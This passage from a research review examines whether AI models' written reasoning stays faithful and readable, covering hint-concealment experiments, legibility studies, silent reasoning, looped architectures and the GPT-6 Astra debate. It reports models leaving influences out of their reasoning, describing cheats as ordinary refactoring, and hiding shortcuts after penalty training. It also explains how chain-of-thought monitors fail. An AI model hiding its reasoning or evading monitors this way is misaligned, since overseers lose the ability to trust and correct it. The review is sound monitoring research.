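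This supports the argument from necessity, but the numbers might have fallen for other reasons. Models mostly didn't follow the computed hints, perhaps because they couldn't decode them or didn't try to, and a hint that models don't follow can't produce hidden influence. The standard for disclosure also differed. For simple hints, the judge required the model to attribute its answer to the hint, while for computed hints the model only had to write out the calculation.

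METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* addresses the first problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer and a prompt that pushed them to use it. In one clue, a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left, and the answer to the mathematics problem is 4 more than the pasta's original length in inches. The pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer is 15. The problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

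METR collected 21,272 responses to prompts with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. Only three responses plausibly left out both any mention of the clue and the steps for working it out.

Showing the steps is a weaker standard than acknowledging the clue. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. This meets the weaker standard because the model shows the arithmetic, even though it lies about where the arithmetic came from. When METR counted only reasoning that acknowledged the clue, models did not reliably do so even for complex clues, where they needed to write out the calculation but not their reason for doing it.

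For many purposes, seeing the calculation in the written reasoning is enough. METR had a second model read the reasoning, without the prompt, and judge whether the first model had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. This task may have been unusually easy, since a page of sums about pasta stands out in a solution to a hard mathematics problem.

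### Openness without necessity

Dhoot and Hao also tested necessity more directly. They built five families of computed hints at three levels of difficulty and calculated how much each model needed to write:

$$\text{decode-necessity} = \text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy when answering at once}$$

If a model decodes a hint every time with written reasoning and 30% of the time without it, its decode-necessity is 0.7. This value differed greatly between models. Most models needed written reasoning to decode hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. GPT-OSS-120B could decode almost no hints without written reasoning.

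The intended difficulty levels mattered much less. Models decoded the longer multiplications silently about as often as the shorter ones. This may be partly because decoding a hint required only the product's remainder after dividing by 4, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. For 381 × 350, a model can work out that 81 and 50 leave remainders of 1 and 2, then multiply these to get 2.

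Dhoot and Hao found little or no correlation between a model's need to write out its reasoning to decode a hint and its concealment of that hint. If this need were the reason models disclosed hints, they should have concealed more of the ones they could decode without writing. No combination of model and hint had a concealment rate above 30%, even where the model didn't need to write anything.

This is good news for overseers at present, because it means models often show their reasoning when they don't have to. But it suggests that much of the openness in these experiments came from the models' propensity to show their reasoning. Dhoot and Hao suspect that this propensity comes from training and could disappear if developers trained models against monitors. The result also doesn't show that necessity has no effect. Concealment was uncommon throughout, which left little variation to explain,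 and necessity would matter most for a model that was trying to hide something, which these models were under no pressure to do.

### Four levels of necessity

A task can require written reasoning even if the influence an overseer cares about does not. A model might need to write out a long diagnosis, for example, but take the patient's age into account silently in a single step. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger and colleagues separate these cases into four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before. The examples in the table are based on their hypothetical model that cheats on a coding task:

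| Level | What requires written reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both simple, such as typing in the outputs that the tests expect |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to write to find out that it can't solve the task, then silently decides on a simple cheat |
| 2 | The influence being monitored | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning at many points, but no part of the reasoning is specifically about it |
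| 3.m | The influence, for at least *m* tokens in a row that are mainly devoted to it | The cheat is complicated and needs a long plan of its own |

Computed hints are probably at level 3, since decoding one takes several reasoning steps that concern only the hint. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at that level if *m* is large enough. It is still unclear whether monitoring works at levels 1 and 2, where the model needs its reasoning but not a separate train of thought about the influence.

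Their test removes one fact from a prompt and measures how the answers change. Let $p_{11}$ be how often the model, when it uses reasoning, answers correctly with the fact, and $p_{01}$ how often it does so without the fact. The fact must then have influenced at least a fraction $R = (p_{11} - p_{01})/p_{11}$ of the correct answers. OpenAI's monitorability score uses the same quantity.

If $\pi$ is the share of correct answers whose reasoning uses the fact openly, the score is

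$$M = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

The test for level 1 adds the condition that a case counts toward the score only if the model, given the fact but no chance to reason, would answer correctly less than 1% of the time. The model therefore can't have known the answer in advance and written a justification for it.

Suppose a model reasons through the same medical case 1,000 times with the patient's sex in the record and gets it right 500 times, so $p_{11} = 0.50$. Without the patient's sex it gets it right 380 times, so $p_{01} = 0.38$. Then

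$$R = \frac{0.50 - 0.38}{0.50} = 0.24$$

At least 120 of the 500 correct answers (24%) must have depended on the patient's sex. If only 10 of the 500 (2%) use it openly in their reasoning, the score is 0.02/0.24, or about 0.08. Nobody can tell which answers were affected, so the score describes the model's overall behaviour on the case, not any single chain of thought.

### Influences that pass through the reasoning unstated

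Bürger and colleagues applied the test to a task in which Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's laboratory results and medical history. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and the record's "query on thyroxine" field influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either openly, and both scores were close to zero. On a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses, age and sex also scored far below 1.

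These percentages are averages over only the cases where the fact raised the model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points and the model needed its reasoning to answer. A language model judged whether the reasoning used each fact, and it didn't count merely repeating the patient's sex at the start. The researchers checked ten chains of thought for each undisclosed influence and agreed with the judge every time.

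The fact might still have influenced the final answer directly, rather than through the reasoning. To test this, Bürger and colleagues had the model reason about a record with the fact missing, and found the earliest point at which its preferred answer stopped changing. They then put the fact back into the record, left the model's stored activations for the reasoning unchanged, and asked for the answer immediately. If the fact influenced the answer directly, the answer should have shifted about as much as in the main experiment. The shift was only about 7% as large for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

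Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, which puts these cases at level 2 or above. They are the main limit on the argument from necessity, because the model needed its written reasoning both to reach the answer and to use the patient's sex, yet the text didn't reveal that the model had used this information.

There may be an innocent explanation. Normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, so the model could call a result high because the patient is a woman without giving that reason. A doctor's notes might do the same, and a reader who knows the ranges could fill in the gap. Bürger and colleagues also consider that the patient's sex might subtly bias many steps, or that the model might reason about it silently. They don't know which explanation is right, and some would worry an overseer much more than others.

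The result may not extend to harmful influences or larger models, because the influences tested were harmless and the largest of the four models had 31 billion parameters. The score counts any fact with a measurable effect as important enough to mention, although the fact may only have tipped close decisions. A model could also get a perfect score by claiming that every fact in the record influenced it.

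### Reliance and disclosure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave models hints that named an option directly, then measured on the same answers how much the models relied on their written reasoning and whether it disclosed the hint. They tracked each model's confidence in the hinted option as it wrote each step. In two of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, that confidence often rose during reasoning that never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning was influencing the answer even though it left out the hint. QwQ-32B did the opposite on some GPQA questions. It credited the hint, but its confidence was high before it began reasoning and barely changed.

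Realistic influences may be especially likely to change a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* compared a casual aside in the prompt with an instruction to act on the same suggestion and hide it. The aside still shifted behaviour, but in two of four settings it was 41 to 46 percentage points harder to detect than the instruction.

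A model can therefore rely on its written reasoning without disclosing everything that influenced its answer. If an answer depends on the written steps, checking those steps is a good way to find errors in the answer. Jia and Mu worry that on hard tasks a model will follow a wrong step before any monitor can intervene, but this matters less if the overseer can read the finished reasoning before anyone acts on the answer. Reliance is much weaker evidence that the stated reasons are complete. An overseer could check every line of one of the thyroid diagnoses, find nothing wrong, and still have no way of knowing that the diagnosis might have been different for a patient of the other sex.

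## Does written reasoning become less readable on harder problems?

Overseers can check a model's written reasoning only if they can follow it. The best-known evidence that reasoning turns into nonsense on hard problems came largely from a badly configured server, and nobody seems to have retested the trend on a properly configured one. There is better evidence that a weaker reader can fail to follow reasoning even when it is clear and correct.

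### The R1 experiment and its rerun

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose claimed that illegibility rises with question difficulty. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. The average illegibility score was 4.3, and some of the reasoning was gibberish, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

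Because R1's weights are public, many companies host it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies, and a host called Targon handled the requests in this experiment. In 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita, and published the results as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*:

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
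|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon figures are nostalgebraist's recount from Jose's files. The paper reported that 29.4% of scores were 7 or more, and the reason for the difference is unclear, but the Novita figure is zero in both counts.

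Legibility scores alone can't show which host was at fault, so it matters whether the answers were correct. Jose recalled that the hosts with readable output were serving a compressed version of R1, which would mean the gibberish came from the real model. But Targon and Novita both seem to have used the same 8-bit compression, and Novita's version gave fewer wrong answers. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, with an average score of at least 7, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the questions were selected for Targon's bad runs.

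DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare them with. A third host, Azure, often returned no final answer, so nostalgebraist dropped it. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results. Jose also accepted that this left some of the paper's claims without good evidence, and said the right approach would have been to test each host's accuracy first instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

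### What is left of the difficulty trend

Jose still thinks the paper has some evidence that models make use of illegible reasoning. In one test with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility and accuracy had very little correlation overall, although they were correlated, positively or negatively, on many individual questions. Jose also points out that illegible text could help a model even if legible text would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun did not rule this out, but suspected that Targon's gibberish did not help at all. Jose's results for Qwen models may also still be valid because they seem to depend less on the host, though Jose is not confident of this.

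The rerun did not compare easy and hard questions, but it suggests that Targon's gibberish was concentrated on hard ones. Even Novita's version got 48% of the worst-affected questions wrong, compared with 28.8% overall. So the trend in the original data may have been real, but a server fault could have caused it.

Suppose that at each token, a faulty server has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the model start writing gibberish. A chain of thought of 2,000 tokens would then have about a 10% chance of containing gibberish, and one of 10,000 tokens about a 39% chance. Models usually write more on harder questions, so gibberish would be more common on those questions even if difficulty didn't affect how clearly the model reasons.

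nostalgebraist published the transcripts and scores, including a run on all the GPQA Diamond questions, so it would take little work to check whether the scores rise with R1's error rate. A full test would also need easier questions. R1's highest score in the main rerun was 5, on questions that it often got wrong, so any remaining trend on a properly working server is probably mild.

Legibility scores from Google DeepMind also suggest that hard questions don't usually produce gibberish. Emmons and colleagues graded the reasoning of five models on GPQA, competition mathematics and other difficult tests. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and R1 scored 99.2%. No chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4. The few chains that lost marks were mostly repetitive or convoluted.

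However, those scores cover only correct answers. In Jose's experiment, about 70% of the chains of thought that scored 7 or more led to wrong answers, so keeping only correct answers would have removed most of the gibberish. The tests also included no easy questions for comparison.

### What judges count as illegible

A language model that grades legibility may mark down text only because it is technical. In the rerun, one of the worst scores went to reasoning with "complex chemical notation that may confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES", a standard way of writing molecules as text, though a chemist could presumably read it. Hard questions tend to need more notation, so illegibility scores could rise with difficulty even if specialists found the reasoning just as clear. Readers had also told Jose that the judge gave some legible reasoning bad scores because it was hard to follow, but Jose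 thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting.

Foreign languages are another source of disagreement. In one example from Emmons and colleagues' rubric, a model is given a question in English about the longest side of a right-angled triangle and reasons correctly in German. This gets zero for legibility because the researchers assume that the reader is the person who asked the question. They also think a monitor should flag unexpected changes of language. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit tasks such as translation.

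*CLORE* (2026), which is about making reasoning more efficient, uses a different definition. Its judges estimate what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant to the task. Garbled multilingual text counts against the response if it doesn't contribute to the solution, so the German reasoning would presumably score well. A clear English digression about the weather would score badly, although Emmons and colleagues could give it full marks for legibility. A finding that "legibility falls on hard problems" could therefore mean that the model changed language, used more notation or went off topic.

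*CLORE* averages the estimates of three commercial models to reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks. That effect can be larger than the differences between the models being graded. When Emmons and colleagues switched the judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3's score fell from 97.3% to 93.6% and R1's from 99.2% to 97.8%. With the original judge, the other four models were all within a point of each other. A fall of two or three points from easy to hard questions would therefore be weak evidence of a real decline.

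Judges are better at catching severe problems. Encoding the reasoning, translating it into an invented language or filling it with nonsense words cut its legibility to between 0% and 50%. Text with missing steps is harder to grade because a capable judge can fill them in. Emmons and colleagues note that the judge's ability determines which steps a model can leave out without losing marks for completeness.

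### Reasoning that a weaker reader can't follow

One way around this is to test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models answering questions from competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and the logic section of a US law school admissions test (LSAT). It then gave the first part of each chain of thought to two much weaker models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, and had them finish the problem.

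Their main score, *transfer utility*, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the points at which the researchers cut the reasoning:

$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of cut-off points and $\mu(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first $x$% of the steps. If the models get 20% of answers right after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is 52.5%. Gibberish should score badly, and so should correct reasoning that skips steps the weak models can't fill in.

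The paper's abstract reports that the highest-performing models rank lowest on transfer utility, but its results are more mixed. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of questions correctly and ranked 10th or 11th of 12 on transfer utility (the paper gives both ranks). But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third. Magistral-Small ranked last, with 62% accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.35, which could easily be due to chance with only 12 models.

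Length was a better guide, since models with longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68). Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second. Concise reasoning may leave out steps that a weak model needs. Length explained only part of the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it (a correlation of 0.73 with the original ranking). They found only a weak relationship between high scores and reasoning that gave away the answer early.

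These scores can't show whether legibility falls with difficulty, because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the larger models had solved. A second experiment is more relevant to overseers. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi-3-Mini, read complete chains of thought and judged whether they were correct. Some contained an error that another model had inserted, while others were natural mistakes on problems that most of the larger models got wrong. The table gives Phi-3-Mini's average F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were justified with the share of wrong reasoning that it caught:

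| Questions | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 0.27 | 0.23 |

F1 depends on how much of the reasoning is wrong to begin with, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The relationship with transfer utility is more informative. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was better at checking models whose reasoning had higher transfer utility, with correlations of 0.85 for inserted errors and 0.81 for natural ones. On GPQA, this advantage disappeared after controlling for length, and for natural errors the relationship was negative even without that control.

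Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a weak model can recheck arithmetic from the written reasoning, but can't verify a claim about chemistry without the relevant background knowledge. Clearer writing would do little to make up for that gap.

Gibberish and reasoning too advanced for the reader therefore need different remedies. Nobody can check gibberish by reading it, so the sensible response is to repair the server or change how the model is trained. A stronger monitor or a specialist may be able to check sound reasoning that is too advanced for the original reader. A low legibility score doesn't distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the relevant difficulty is how hard the task is for the overseer.

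A reader who understands every sentence of a model's reasoning may still not be able to tell which ones influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured the influence of individual steps and tested how well the text alone showed which steps were important. It showed this reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when the answer was correct.

### Commercial models

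OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of strange reasoning that a hosting error doesn't seem to explain. A discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One participant argues that this is language drift, meaning the model's writing gradually changed because nothing in training kept it close to ordinary English. They think it is unlikely to be an efficient shorthand, which wouldn't need to repeat the same word. The discussion also compares this kind of reasoning to private notes, which can be useful to their author but illegible to everyone else.

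In nostalgebraist's experience, o3's reasoning on GPQA usually starts odd but readable and soon turns into strings like this, whereas R1's stays fluent even when it is long. If that is right, o3's reasoning would probably be less readable on harder problems, because it would be longer. But this is one user's impression, with no scores for easy and hard questions.

The evidence on newer models is also mostly qualitative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors get less information from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. On impossible coding tasks, Astra also often described a cheat as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but does not treat it as proof of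 deliberate concealment. This differs from word salad because every sentence may be easy to read and still give the wrong impression.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers publish. It quotes Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", although the company also found the model harder to monitor than earlier ones. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language versions of the agents' reasoning next to the original. Davies and Bearman presume it did so because readers would struggle with the original.

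They recommend that developers publish average legibility scores for each type of task, using the 0-to-4 scale and counting only tasks that the model solves. Of the three companies they examined, only Google DeepMind reports legibility in this form. The companies define legibility differently, so outsiders can't reliably compare their models. Scores by task type would show whether legibility falls as tasks get harder only if developers also separated easy tasks from hard ones.

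### When overseers see only a summary

Outsiders can't run such a comparison on many commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their programming interfaces return only summaries of the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) also reports that OpenAI returns only summaries, but says that Anthropic returns raw reasoning to callers who request it. It also says that Google shows the full reasoning in its web console but not through its programming interface.

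A summary can be readable even if the original reasoning is gibberish, so a readable summary is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is readable. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries displayed for Claude models are about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and can miss its substance. If a less capable model writes the summaries, they may be least accurate on hard problems, for the same reason that Phi-3-Mini struggled with graduate science.

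Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. For example, competitors could train on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers did something similar in early 2026, when they shared raw reasoning from their internal models with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

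## How hard must a task be before a model has to write its reasoning down?

Even full access to a model's raw reasoning is of little use if the model can reach its answer without writing any. Overseers can count on a model to write its reasoning down only when a task is too hard to solve otherwise, and the level of difficulty at which this happens rose quickly in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example, and OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

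### What sets the threshold

A transformer does a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, so it has to write out part of any calculation that is long enough. A model's *no-CoT capability* is the hardest set of tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. Suppose one task needs 3 useful steps in sequence, another 10 and a third 30. A model that can fit 4 of these steps into its layers has to write out its reasoning on the second and third tasks. A later model that can fit 12 has to do so only on the third. The later model can do the second task without writing out its reasoning, even though the task is just as hard for the overseer to check as before.

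The number of layers limits how many reasoning steps a model can do without writing them down, but models can fall far short of that limit, as Xin's box-swapping experiment showed. Training can therefore teach a model to use its existing layers better, so that it can handle much harder tasks before it has to write its reasoning down.

It can also teach a model a method that needs fewer steps. Adding 16 numbers one at a time takes 15 additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only four rounds, because a transformer can do all the additions in a round at once. So the number of steps a task needs depends partly on what the model has learned.

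### Forty minutes of mathematics

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down its reasoning, competition problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. For the earlier models AISI tested, the figure was about 6 minutes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had written when Astra came out that it seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

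Researchers usually estimate such a *time horizon* by giving a model many problems with known or estimated human solution times, then fitting a curve to its success rate. A simple version is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $b$ sets how steeply success falls and $h$ is the horizon, the time at which the model gets half the problems right. If $b = 1$, a model with a 40-minute horizon solves 80% of 10-minute problems and 25% of two-hour ones. A model with a 6-minute horizon still solves 13% of the 40-minute problems. The threshold is therefore gradual, and an overseer can't assume that a model needed to write just because a problem was beyond its horizon.

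The minutes are also only a loose measure of the number of sequential steps, which is what matters for whether a model has to write its reasoning down. A student might spend most of the 40 minutes on dead ends or trying to remember a theorem, while a model that recognises the type of problem skips that work. Competition problems are especially likely to resemble something in the training data. The human times are themselves estimates, and they probably vary a lot between students.

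The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of task. In the September 2026 tests without written reasoning, Astra did far worse on sudoku than on graduate science questions, possibly because sudoku involves more steps that depend on one another. The exact ratio of 40 to 6 may not mean much, but errors in the human times alone are unlikely to explain a change that large, since they would affect every model tested on the same problems.

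### Pretraining

OpenAI researchers studied what moves the threshold in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that two things improve reasoning without a chain of thought: some changes to a model's architecture, and lower *perplexity* in the base model, the version that exists before any training in how to reason or behave. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

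$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

One likely reason for the link is that a base model can't write notes before each prediction. To predict what follows "The product of 4,738 and 6,291 is", it has to compute the answer in its layers. Textbooks, code and exam answers often leave out the working, and a model that predicts them better has probably learned to do more of that working without writing it down.

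Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can instead increase *controllability*, which is how far a model can change its written reasoning when asked to. This is separate from how much the model can do without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

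If the link with perplexity holds, the threshold may now be rising faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's pretraining progress across 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these measurements in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity grew from about 2% to about 14%.

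The test data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so progress on other text may have been slower. The second line also covers less than a year. Silent reasoning may not improve in step with perplexity, since a small gain in prediction could come from many easy tokens or from a few that require real calculation.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, goes further and argues that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to more silent capability. The post's evidence is a strong correlation between the two. Newer models tend to be larger and better trained in many ways at once, so a correlation across models can't isolate the effect of perplexity. For forecasting, though, the correlation may be enough. The post asks all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

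### Running the same layers again

The architectural change that has caused most concern is *recurrent depth*, also called looping. A looped transformer sends each token through some or all of its layers several times before it writes the next one. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the effective depth as

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \times L_{\text{loop}}$$

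where $L_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of layers that run once, $L_{\text{loop}}$ is the number that repeat and $T$ is the number of passes. Three published models show the range:

| Model | Layers that run once | Layers that repeat | Passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Looping saves memory because the model stores each repeated layer only once. But Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate ones.

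Extra passes seem to help with reasoning more than with recall. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Huginn's scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while its scores on GSM8K and a coding test kept improving. We would expect this pattern if looping lets a model handle harder tasks before it has to write its reasoning down.

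Looping only adds computation before each token, and a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Some news coverage wrongly implied that looping replaces written reasoning altogether.

### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Fortune*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

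Pachocki called the reporting confused. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Gizmodo noted that he did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

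If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is no deeper than an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers as GPT-4. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) relays the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. The post describes this as reassuring and offers a guess of three or four passes for Astra.

But limiting a model's depth does not set a matching limit on the problems it can solve without writing. Doubling the depth could more than double the difficulty of those problems, because a few extra steps may be enough to finish a method that would otherwise fail. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity about such limits. They told him that a depth limit gives significant protection only if it is very low. An older proposal discussed in the post would count a model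 as relying mainly on text unless it could do 100,000 operations in sequence without writing. GPT-3 does about 400 per token, so a model could loop through a network of that depth nearly 250 times and still count as relying mainly on text.

Greenblatt worried mainly about later models, because OpenAI had kept the number of passes low for Astra but might easily be able to raise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

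Published models give mixed evidence on this. Huginn can make use of 64 passes, twice its training average. But another team found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of passes used in training, according to the post's literature summary, which Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote. Larger models have tended to use fewer passes. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses only two. Nanbeige's developers tried a third pass and decided that the small gain didn't justify the extra computation.

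The number of companies that copy the design will depend partly on how much it saves. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, which matched the models on computation per token, parameters and working memory. It estimated a saving of 7% to 18% in training, which is still enough to interest a company that spends billions on training.

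Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but doubts that looping explains the model's short reasoning. More capable models make fewer mistakes and so write less. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. If asked which two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 21, a weaker model might write that it tried 5 and 5, got 25, and moved on to 3 and 7, while a stronger one would write only "3 and 7".

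This explanation may well be right, but it is less comforting than Raschka suggests, because the text is identical whether the stronger model found the answer immediately or silently tried 5 and 5. OpenAI's November findings are also consistent with both causes, since lower perplexity and some architectural changes each increased silent reasoning.

### Do more passes reduce disclosure?

Wang and colleagues tested this on the two Ouro models (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters), which can run with different numbers of passes. They gave the models questions with the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning credited the guess. They used OpenAI's ratio to estimate how often the guess must have mattered.

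Scores fell on logic, science and engineering questions as the number of passes rose from four to eight, but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. The largest fall was on logic, from 77.9% to 41.8% for the smaller model. The prompts told the model to keep the guess out of its reasoning, so these declines are weak evidence about what looped models disclose by default.

Difficulty did not explain which scores fell. The models' success rates on the health questions and the safety questions were very different, yet neither set showed a consistent decline in scores. The reasoning also didn't get systematically shorter with more passes. In the examples that Wang and colleagues examined, models running more passes tended to treat the guess as a check on their own work or leave it out.

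They also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With normal prompts, it averaged 81.4%, while the others averaged between 67.2% and 76.9%. The models differed in training as well as architecture, so the comparison can't show that looping helps, but it counts against the idea that any looped model must be less open. Nanbeige makes only two passes, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that make many.

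### Training that hides the reasoning

A model can also disclose less when its tasks stay the same. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training accident in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have greatly overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

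OpenAI also accidentally graded the written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, found the analysis mostly reassuring and reported an 80% reduction in its author's concern about deploying the models. The two companies' results may differ because a penalty aimed at one kind of behaviour gives a model a more direct reason to stop mentioning that behaviour. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor.

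Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a final training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, without using a monitor or any labels. This improved monitorability in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained to compress its reasoning. Such training can encourage a model to write out steps it could do silently, but it can't make writing them necessary, so on tasks below the threshold, overseers would still depend on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down.

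## What should overseers do if explanations weaken with difficulty?

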